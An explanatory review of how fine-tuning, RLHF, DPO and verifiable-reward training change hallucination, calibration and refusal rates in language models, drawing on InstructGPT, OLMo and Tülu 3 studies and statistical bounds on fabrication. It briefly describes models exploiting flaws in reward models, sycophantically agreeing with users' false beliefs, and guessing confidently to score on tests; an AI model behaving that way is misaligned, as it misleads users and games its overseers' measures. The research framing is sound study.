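# How far fine-tuning and human feedback reduce factual errors in language models

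## How language models are trained, and the ways they get facts wrong

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to produce a base model. Post-training is everything they then do to turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. They train it on example answers, on people's judgements of its answers, and on problems whose answers a program can check.

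Assistants built this way still state falsehoods as fact. These statements are usually called hallucinations. One kind is fabrication, in which the model produces a specific made-up detail, such as a date or a citation. Developers often hope that post-training will reduce both, but it is unclear whether it removes the tendency to fabricate or only changes how often and where fabrication happens.

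### From base model to assistant

A base model continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with what look like scraps of web pages, including text about the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, gives Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stops. The base model could already supply the fact, and post-training added the habit of answering.

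Pretraining teaches the base model to give high probability to text that resembles its training text, with no separate test for truth. A claim that many pages repeat therefore becomes probable even if it is false. When a sentence calls for an obscure person's birthday, some date will usually be more probable than a statement that the birthday is unknown.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize, is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but developers calculate it only on the replies, not on the user's words. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for this stage and the two after it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a team of about 40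 contractors and an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts. SFT teaches the model the form of a helpful reply, but it also trains the model to reproduce every fact in the example answers, whether or not that fact appeared in the pretraining data.

The contractors also compared answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking; four answers yield six pairs, nine yield 36. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a language model altered to put out a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The number means something only by comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired choices, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

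P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it treats people as equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88%. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Whether an answer is true affects the loss only through people's choices. For InstructGPT, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training data and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

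Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a judge. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. If this goes on too long, the model finds answers that score well through flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

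maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the frozen starting model, which for InstructGPT was the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers π generates. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

The penalty can preserve the starting model's tendency to fabricate. Lambert derives the optimal solution to this objective, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the starting model's probabilities are reweighted by reward. If the starting model is ten times as likely to invent a birthday as to reply "I don't know", the admission becomes the more likely reply at the optimum only if the reward model scores it higher by more than β · ln 10, or about 2.3β. If the two replies score equally, the invented birthday remains ten times as likely.

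Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can use to train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These pairs usually exist before training starts, and other models often wrote them, so the model may never get feedback on the falsehoods it would produce itself. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Lambert notes that both answers often become less probable, the rejected one more so, and that the practical effect is not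 well known.

The newest of the main methods, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), was named in *Tulu 3* (2024). It replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer against a key or runs the model's code against tests, typically giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, drop the KL penalty at this stage, partly because a check is harder to exploit than a learned reward. The score no longer depends on human preferences, but a check that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer rewards guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

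In practice, developers combine these methods. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs and RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had two rounds of SFT with a large RLVR run between them, and a last round that combined checks with reward models. Some newer models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, begin as separate specialists whose skills the developers then train into one model. Leading companies do not publish their full recipes, so researchers need checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from just before and just after a stage to attribute a change in truthfulness to it. Outsiders seldom have these checkpoints.

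Lambert describes the lighter forms of post-training as elicitation, meaning that they draw out abilities the base model already has. If that is right, such training cannot be the main source of facts the base model lacks, and it affects fabrication mostly by changing what the model does when a fact is missing. Lambert expects this description to become less accurate as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing budget.

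### Five kinds of factual error

A model that says people use ten percent of their brains is repeating a popular misconception it learned from text people wrote. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions about such errors, calls them "imitative falsehoods" and treats them as unlikely to disappear as models grow. This is plausible because a model that gets better at predicting web text may also get better at reproducing the myths in it.

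A fabricated detail about an obscure subject has a different origin, since there may be no well-known wrong answer to copy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The model can also contradict a document the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary states that the agency rejected it. Missing knowledge did not cause this error, since the correct answer was in the article.

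A model sometimes stores a fact but fails to recall it. For example, it may correctly name the engineer who designed a certain bridge, but give the wrong bridge when asked which one that engineer designed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts the model never stored (empty shelves) from stored facts it cannot reach (lost keys). According to the survey of earlier work in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), recall tends to be weaker for less popular facts and can depend on the direction of the question.

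The fifth kind of error is sycophancy, in which a model sacrifices accuracy to agree with a user's mistaken belief, whether stated or implied. For example, a model that names Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia may agree with a user who writes that it is surely Sydney.

A training method can reduce one of these errors without affecting another. Training on example answers that correct the ten-percent myth does not teach the model anyone's birthday. Training a model to admit ignorance may stop it from inventing the birthday, but does not fix the error in the Ebola summary. A reward learned from people's preferences may even make the model less likely to repeat myths that raters recognise, but more likely to agree with myths they believe.

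Researchers often cannot tell from the answer alone which kind of error a model has made. A wrong date may be an invention or a failure of recall, and they have to question the model in other ways or examine its internal states to find out which.

Studies also disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations. Broadly defined, a hallucination is any false statement that a model presents as fact. Ouyang and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for made-up information in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what the input contains. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, count an output as a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the training data or the supplied text, whether or not it is true. By that definition, repeating a myth that the training data supports is a factual error but not a hallucination. Conversely, if a document says the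 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and the user asks what the document says, the answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination. Many papers call hallucinations that conflict with the supplied text "intrinsic" and all others "extrinsic". Others distinguish "faithfulness" from "factuality", later terms whose history appears in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Hallucination rates from two studies are comparable only if both define the term the same way.

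### What to count

Even with an agreed definition, the same set of answers can lead to different conclusions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know". An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a total, and studies differ in what they count in that total.

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 45.

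| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50/100 = 50% | 45/100 = 45% |
| Errors among all questions | 45/100 = 45% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Errors among attempted questions | 45/95 = 47.4% | 10/55 = 18.2% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 45/50 = 90% | 10/55 = 18.2% |

Model A wins on accuracy and loses on everything else. (Model B's last two figures agree by coincidence: it attempted 55 questions and also failed to answer 55 correctly.)

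Different error rates can also rank models differently. Suppose model C gets 90 questions right and 9 wrong, and abstains on one. It errs on 9% of all questions and 9.1% of attempted ones, both lower than model B's rates. But it gave false answers to nine of the ten questions it did not answer correctly, a rate of 90%, the same as model A's. Model C has more of the facts, but it almost always answers even when it lacks one.

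The last row of the table is therefore the most useful for judging whether post-training removes the tendency to fabricate, since the other error rates can fall simply because a model has learned more. It is still an imperfect guide, because it also counts myths and failures of recall, and a low figure on one test may only mean that the test resembles the training questions. If the tendency were gone, the figure would also stay low on unfamiliar subjects and in long answers.

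A model that abstains on every question scores zero in every row that counts errors, except the error rate among attempted questions, which is undefined because the model attempted none. Studies of cautious models therefore need to measure coverage, meaning how much correct information a model still gives after training for caution. Suppose model B is model A after such training, and all 45 of its correct answers are ones that model A also gave. It has kept 90% of model A's correct answers, losing 5 while avoiding 35 false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. If abstaining does no harm, model A is better only where a false answer does less than one seventh as much harm as a correct answer does good.

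None of these counts reflects how sure the model was. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects to scoring by correctness alone because it treats a confident error and a suitably hedged one alike. Measuring calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, partly addresses this. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) traces the idea to a 1982 example about a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its answers, or ask it for a percentage. Even perfect calibration may not help in deciding which answers to withhold, as when a model is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence.

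## Models compared before and after each training stage

In 2022 OpenAI compared InstructGPT with its base model and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The Allen Institute for AI now publishes a checkpoint from each training stage of its Tülu 3 and OLMo models, so outsiders can compare one stage with the next.

### InstructGPT

The contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers also marked hallucinations in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied article. Ouyang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 41% for GPT-3, the base model, and 21% for the finished InstructGPT.

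Those two figures leave out the model OpenAI made with SFT alone. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the OpenAI web page that announced the models in January 2022, gives rates for all three, pooled across model sizes: 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for the RLHF model. The paper gives 21% for the RLHF model, but either figure is well below GPT-3's rate and more than twice the SFT model's.

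OpenAI started RLHF from a different SFT model than the one in this comparison. It trained the compared SFT model for 16 passes through the example answers, but the model it used to start RLHF had only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. Without a hallucination rate for that starting model, nobody can say whether RLHF raised the rate, undoing part of what SFT had achieved, or lowered it.

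The raters nevertheless preferred the RLHF model, choosing the largest InstructGPT model's answer over the largest SFT model's 73% of the time across all kinds of prompt. Invented details in summaries probably had little influence on this preference or on the reward model, because summarising, answering from a supplied text and extracting information together made up under 9% of the reward model's training prompts.

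TruthfulQA ranks the same models differently. It consists of 817 short questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Its creators picked many of them because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong. "I have no comment" counts as a true answer, so the test has a second score for answers that are both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues graded the answers with models trained for that purpose. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included six example questions with answers:

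| TruthfulQA score | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| True and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

SFT cut false answers from 72% to 49%, but almost all of the reduction came from uninformative answers. InstructGPT, the RLHF model, gave false answers 29% of the time, and nearly all of its true answers were informative. It therefore repeated far fewer myths than the SFT model, although it made up more information in closed-domain tasks.

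The TruthfulQA gains depended on model size and on the prompt. The smallest InstructGPT model gave slightly fewer true answers than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest SFT model gave true answers 85% of the time and the largest InstructGPT model 61%. However, 32% of the InstructGPT model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 21% of the SFT model's.

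### Confidence and avoidance

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 drew attention to a different drawback, the loss of calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as finding that instruction tuning (SFT on examples of instructions and replies) and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Base models, by contrast, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

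Calibration matters for fabrication because a well-calibrated model assigns low probability to many of the answers it invents. If a base model gives an invented birthday a probability of 5%, a developer can write software that withholds the answer. But if post-training raises that probability to 95% without teaching the model the date, the software no longer withholds it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists several other studies that found the same loss of calibration. It traces part of the loss to post-trained models being more confident in an answer that appears in the conversation as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. Developers may therefore be able to recover some calibration without further training by changing how they ask for a confidence estimate.

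*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer members of several model families. The early models often avoided questions. Larger models with more post-training avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers much more often, including on hard questions where human checkers frequently missed the mistakes. Size and post-training changed together across much of the comparison, so it does not show which training stage caused the change. It does show that a model can become more capable and still answer a larger share of all questions wrongly, because it now attempts questions it used to avoid.

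### Popular misconceptions in open models

Public checkpoints allow the stages to be measured separately. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which a model must pick an answer and cannot reply "I have no comment". OLMo 2 scored 38% as a base model, 45% after SFT, 47% after DPO and 45% at the end of post-training. The Tülu 3 model built on Llama 3.1 rose from 41% to 50% with SFT, then fell to 49% after DPO and 48% at the end of post-training.

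In both lineages, almost all of the improvement came at the SFT stage. In InstructGPT, by contrast, SFT mostly produced evasive answers, and the large gain in informative answers appeared in the RLHF model. The difference in test format may explain this, since a multiple-choice test gives no credit for evasion and doesn't require a fluent answer.

The gain probably does not come from new knowledge, because neither lineage moved by more than two points at any stage on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects. Correcting myths cannot explain all of it either. SFT also raised OLMo 2's score from 68% to 77% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that has little to do with misconceptions. Some of the improvement on both tests may reflect better handling of multiple-choice questions, especially as the base and post-trained models received their questions in different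 formats.

### Biographies from OLMo 3

Long answers leave more room for fabrication. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) asked the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. One language model split each biography into individual claims, and another checked the claims against the person's page. The study left out claims that the checker could not judge.

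| OLMo 3 7B, 500 biographies | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Supported claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| Share of claims supported | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| FActScore | 34.7% | 66.3% | 72.4% |

FActScore is the average share of supported claims per biography. Refusals count as fully supported here, so the score is a poor measure of how accurate the model is when it does answer. Without refusals, the average is about 34% for the SFT checkpoint, 44% for DPO and 49% for RLVR. The gain from SFT to RLVR is then 15 or 16 points, compared with 38 when refusals are included.

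By a rough count from the table, the SFT checkpoint made about 10,500 unsupported claims and the RLVR checkpoint about 4,500. Most of the drop came from writing fewer biographies. The biographies that were written averaged about 21 unsupported claims each after SFT, 21 after DPO and 17 after RLVR. If the average had stayed at 21, the RLVR checkpoint's refusals alone would have produced around four fifths of the reduction.

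Refusals may explain part of even the remaining fifth. If the model declines to write about the most obscure people, its remaining biographies cover better-known ones, and a higher share of its claims will be right even if it is no more accurate about any given person. Becker and colleagues compared answers person by person for a different model, Qwen 3 4B, after their own version of SFT, and found that it refused almost exclusively on people about whom an ordinary SFT model hallucinates. If OLMo 3 behaves similarly, it mostly refuses where it would otherwise have hallucinated.

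The loss in coverage depends on how it is measured. The RLVR checkpoint gave slightly more supported claims in total than the SFT checkpoint because its biographies were more informative. But it declined 229 of the 500 requests, and nearly half of the checked claims in the other 271 biographies were still unsupported.

A second test, WildHalu, shows how much the result depends on the refusals. It consists of 500 requests for information about people and things from fields such as computing, finance and geography, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Claims in the answers are checked against Google results. OLMo 3 refused only 7 of these requests after SFT, 25 after DPO and 29 after RLVR. The share of supported claims hardly changed, from 77.9% to 76.6% and then 78.5%, so more than a fifth were unsupported at every stage.

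Becker and colleagues did not include the base model in this comparison, so their figures cannot show whether OLMo 3's SFT stage increased fabrication.

OLMo 3 also remained poor at noticing fabrication by others. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly the model distinguished sound sources from unsound ones, using about 7,680 trials per checkpoint. On a scale where zero means no distinction, its sensitivity to incoherent methods fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.61 after the last round of RLVR. Its sensitivity to fabricated statistics was 0.02 after SFT and 0.06 after the last round of RLVR.

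### Confident errors in Tülu 3 and other models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, reach a much more negative conclusion about post-training. They asked models 22,267 short factual questions before and after this stage. PopQA, which covers obscure as well as famous subjects, supplied 12,509 of the questions, and TriviaQA, a collection by trivia enthusiasts, supplied the other 9,758. The prompt asked for the name alone.

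The measure of confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, p̄ = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens. A wrong answer with p̄ of at least 0.95 counted as a confident error. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors by hand and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes, so faulty grading does not explain the confident errors.

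Across five pairs of base and post-trained models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. The Tülu 3 checkpoints show the growth stage by stage:

| Tülu 3 8B, 22,267 questions | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Confident errors, share of all questions | 0.28% | 1.16% | 2.79% | 3.83% |
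| Confident correct answers, share of all questions | 6.5% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
| Errors among confident answers | 4.1% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% |

Post-training made the model more confident generally, and most of the newly confident answers were right. Confident correct answers rose by about 4,000 and confident errors by 789, so the 13-fold rise in confident errors does not mean that the model became 13 times less truthful. The most informative figure is the share of errors among confident answers, calculated in the last row from the two rows above it. This share would have stayed near 4% if the extra confidence had been fully justified, but it more than tripled.

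The final model's overconfidence is harder to judge in absolute terms. If each token in a three-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.86, so a well-calibrated model could be wrong on about 14% of answers right at the threshold. The comparison between stages is more reliable because Tülu 3's answers stayed about three tokens long throughout.

The other lineage with public checkpoints is Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral 7B. Its confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to answer length. The SFT model replied in whole sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" or "official", which have many possible alternatives, lowered the average probability. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the SFT model had 1,473 confident errors and the base model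 had 1,341.

They also measure entropy at the first token, or how widely the model spreads its probability there, which is meant to be independent of answer length. For Tülu 3, it fell at every stage, from 3.6 to 2.8, 2.2 and 1.9. In answers of about three tokens, the first token usually begins the name, so the fall suggests that the model settles on one candidate sooner. Zephyr's entropy also fell, from 3.1 to 2.0 and then 0.7, but its answers after DPO were 30 to 40 tokens long, so the low figure may only mean that the model nearly always begins a sentence the same way.

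The prompt format also accounts for part of the effect. The base models saw two worked examples before each question, whereas the post-trained models normally received the question in their chat format. Huang and colleagues also tested the post-trained models with a bare question and no chat format. Confident errors fell from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B, whose base model made 18, and from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, whose base model made 63. They conclude that changes to the model itself account for most of the overconfidence. Their results support this only narrowly for Mistral, and for Llama 3 about 85% of the increase disappeared without the chat format. Even without it, post-trained models made at least four times as many confident errors as base models.

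The paper is unreliable on whether post-training made the models more or less accurate. In one table, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B falls from 55.3% to 45.6% over all the questions. In another, it rises on both question sets, from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. The two tables cannot both be right, because the base model's combined accuracy is higher than its accuracy on either set. The increase in confident errors appears in every version of the data, but the paper is weak evidence about errors overall.

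Repeating a question does not expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers from Mistral 7B with some randomness, the model repeated the same wrong name in 68% of its confident errors. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai were easier to catch, because asking again produced a different date.

Reinforcement learning does not always make a model's confidence less useful. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared reasoning models trained with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the weaker model's own attempts. After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence before reasoning poorly predicted whether it would solve the problem. Its confidence after reasoning was the most useful of the three training methods, and good enough to pick out reliable answers. Huang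 and colleagues asked models for a name without any reasoning, so their results do not cover confidence after reasoning.

### Whether the two results conflict

OLMo 3's share of supported claims rose over its training stages, while Tülu 3's confident errors multiplied over the same sequence of stages. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

Becker and colleagues counted claims in long answers without considering the model's confidence. Their models could refuse to answer, and each refusal kept about 20 unsupported claims out of the total. Huang and colleagues asked for only a name, which discourages refusals, and counted only errors the model made with high confidence. If the model's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 60% to 96%, their count increases by one, while an ordinary error rate stays the same.

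Post-training could teach a model to decline requests about people it barely recognises and also make the same model more confident in everything it does say. Its biographies would then contain fewer unsupported claims in total, and the remaining errors would be harder to spot. The OLMo 3 figures fit the first change and the Tülu 3 figures fit the second, but neither study applied both measures to the same checkpoints, so the idea that both changes occur in one model remains a conjecture.

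The studies also don't cover all the same stages. Tülu 3's confident errors quadrupled between the base model and SFT, their largest relative increase. Becker and colleagues did not include a base model, so they could not check for a similar jump in OLMo 3.

Post-training can evidently make a model refuse more or less often, depending on what the developers reward. In the models that Zhou and colleagues studied, avoidance fell with size and post-training, while in OLMo 3 it rose steeply at the DPO stage.

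### Differences between stages other than the method

Each before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of a stage's data, method and settings, so these tables cannot be used to rank SFT, DPO and RLVR as methods.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the preference data for OLMo 2's DPO stage was made. Twenty outside models and some of OLMo 2's own SFT checkpoints wrote candidate answers, and GPT-4o scored each one for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers averaged the four scores, took the best answer as the preferred one and picked one of the others as the rejected one. If the model makes fewer errors after such a stage, the reason may be GPT-4o's judgement of what is true, and DPO with other preference data might increase errors. OLMo 2's SFT data also included 10,983 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset built to teach models when not to comply,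 so even the SFT checkpoint had some training in refusing requests.

The length and style of a model's answers change between stages along with the training data. OLMo 3's biographies contained about 31 checked claims each after SFT and 38 after DPO, and a longer biography can include more true and more false details. The stages also come in a fixed order, so these comparisons measure RLVR's effect only on models that have already been through SFT and DPO.

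Huang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the training method by changing one thing at a time in DPO. For each pair of answers, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the change in the rejected answer's. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is −β · σ(−βΔ). The slope's magnitude shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart even when nothing the model has learned favours either. Their modified version stops this once βΔ reaches 3.8, or a lower ceiling when the starting model's confidence is low.

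Mistral 7B Instruct, which made 1,615 confident errors beforehand, was trained on the same 3,000 preference pairs separately with ordinary DPO and with the capped version. One pass through the pairs made little difference, with 1,630 errors under ordinary DPO and 1,591 under the capped version. After eight passes, the model trained with ordinary DPO made 2,409 confident errors, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% after the first pass to 43.8%. The model trained with the capped version made 1,559 and lost no accuracy. Prolonged DPO can therefore produce confident errors by itself. It is unclear how much of Tülu 3's increase came about this way, because its preference data was so much larger that even one pass involves much more training.

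OLMo 3's refusals jumped at DPO, but the model can also learn to refuse without preference training. Becker and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 base model with SFT alone, on example answers rewritten to leave out facts it could not recall. It then refused to write 120 of the 500 biographies, compared with 3 after SFT on the original answers.

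## The statistical argument for why guessing arises and survives

When a language model lacks a fact, it often invents one instead of replying "I don't know". To explain this, Kalai and colleagues first prove that pretraining tends to produce a model that guesses, even if every sentence in the training text is true. They then argue that guessing survives post-training because developers judge models mainly by tests on which a guess can earn points but "I don't know" earns none. Santosh Vempala, who presented the work, called it "entirely theoretical". The argument about post-training also depends on a claim about how companies choose their models, which has weaker evidence behind it.

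### Writing statements and sorting them

The proof compares writing valid statements with sorting a mixed set of statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model assigns a probability to every statement it could write, so it can also sort statements by labeling those above some probability cutoff as valid. Kalai and colleagues show that if a calibrated model sorts badly, it must also write errors.

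They consider a finite set of plausible statements and leave out gibberish. Each statement is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in the set E), and the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the pile consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, and half consists of errors picked at random. The cutoff is 1/|E|, or one divided by the number of possible errors. For any base model, according to what the paper calls Corollary 1,

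err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

On the left, err is the probability that the model writes an error. The term err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up.

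If a model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly and both corrections are negligible, at least 20% of the statements it writes are errors.

The factor of two arises because valid statements and errors each fill only half of the pile. If the model rates an error as valid, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model may also rate some true statements as invalid. If these make up 30% of real text, they make up 15% of the pile, and a calibrated model also puts 30% of its probability on statements below the cutoff. The true statements below the cutoff hold very little of that probability, at most |V|/|E| in total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to errors.

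The bound is informative only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave its high-rated statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down by a single factor would reduce its training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to that factor. Once training has settled at a minimum, this slope should be near zero, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the rescaling. A small δ doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

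A language model's error rate depends on the kind of material. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells words. Counting letters is harder for a model that reads words as tokens. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 or 3 Ds, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid such counting errors, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

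### Facts that appear only once

The argument about birthdays comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Vempala. It uses a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much a sample has missed. If someone catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, about 20% of further catches should belong to species not yet seen. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated base model writes about such people roughly that often and has a 1 in 365 chance of picking the right date, so it should get at least about 20% of the birthdays it states wrong.

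The 2023 proof covered text written without any question, and did not allow for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025. For N training examples, with 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and the third term accounts for chance in sampling. With a singleton rate of 20%, the wrong-answer term subtracts about half a percentage point. The sampling term subtracts 12 points when N is 1 million and 1.5 points when N is 100 million, so the result stays close to 20% only for very large training sets.

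Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text does not solve the problem of guessing. A calibrated base model learns to say "I don't know" about as often as the writers of that text did. Those writers mostly answered when they knew the answer, but the model answers about as often as they did even though it lacks their knowledge.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

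This account does not explain invented citations well, though they are one of the best-known forms of fabrication. Authors, universities and indexes all list the same publications, so most titles should appear in the training text several times. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented citations are not statistically necessary, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. They conclude the same about the necessity of errors in summaries, because a system could check each summary against the source and discard the bad ones.

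Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, such as an actor, a co-star, a title and a year, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate could stay so far below the share of one-off facts because miscalibration rose too. They used the bound as a guide and did not check it exactly, so their result supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

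Researchers deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. In language models fine-tuned on short biographies, this repetition helped significantly in six of eight set-ups.

### How a model can escape the bound

Errors are unavoidable only for a model that stays calibrated, as measured by δ. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large and the bound no longer requires any errors. Post-training can move a language model in this direction, because the model no longer has to match the frequencies of its training text. Despite its title, *Calibrated Language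 Models Must Hallucinate* warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

A large δ does not guarantee fewer errors, because a model can lose calibration either by abstaining more or by becoming more confident in its fabrications, as Tülu 3 did when its confident errors multiplied. The loss of calibration that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that post-training reduced fabrication.

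Another line of theory holds that avoiding errors by saying less reduces the breadth of a model's output. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a learner that sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language, drawn from an infinite list of candidates, and must produce new valid strings. They proved that the learner can eventually stop making errors, but their method may give up much of the language's variety. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) then proved that, for most such lists, a large class of models that includes next-token predictors cannot both avoid errors and cover the full range of valid strings. Covering too little of that range is called "mode collapse".

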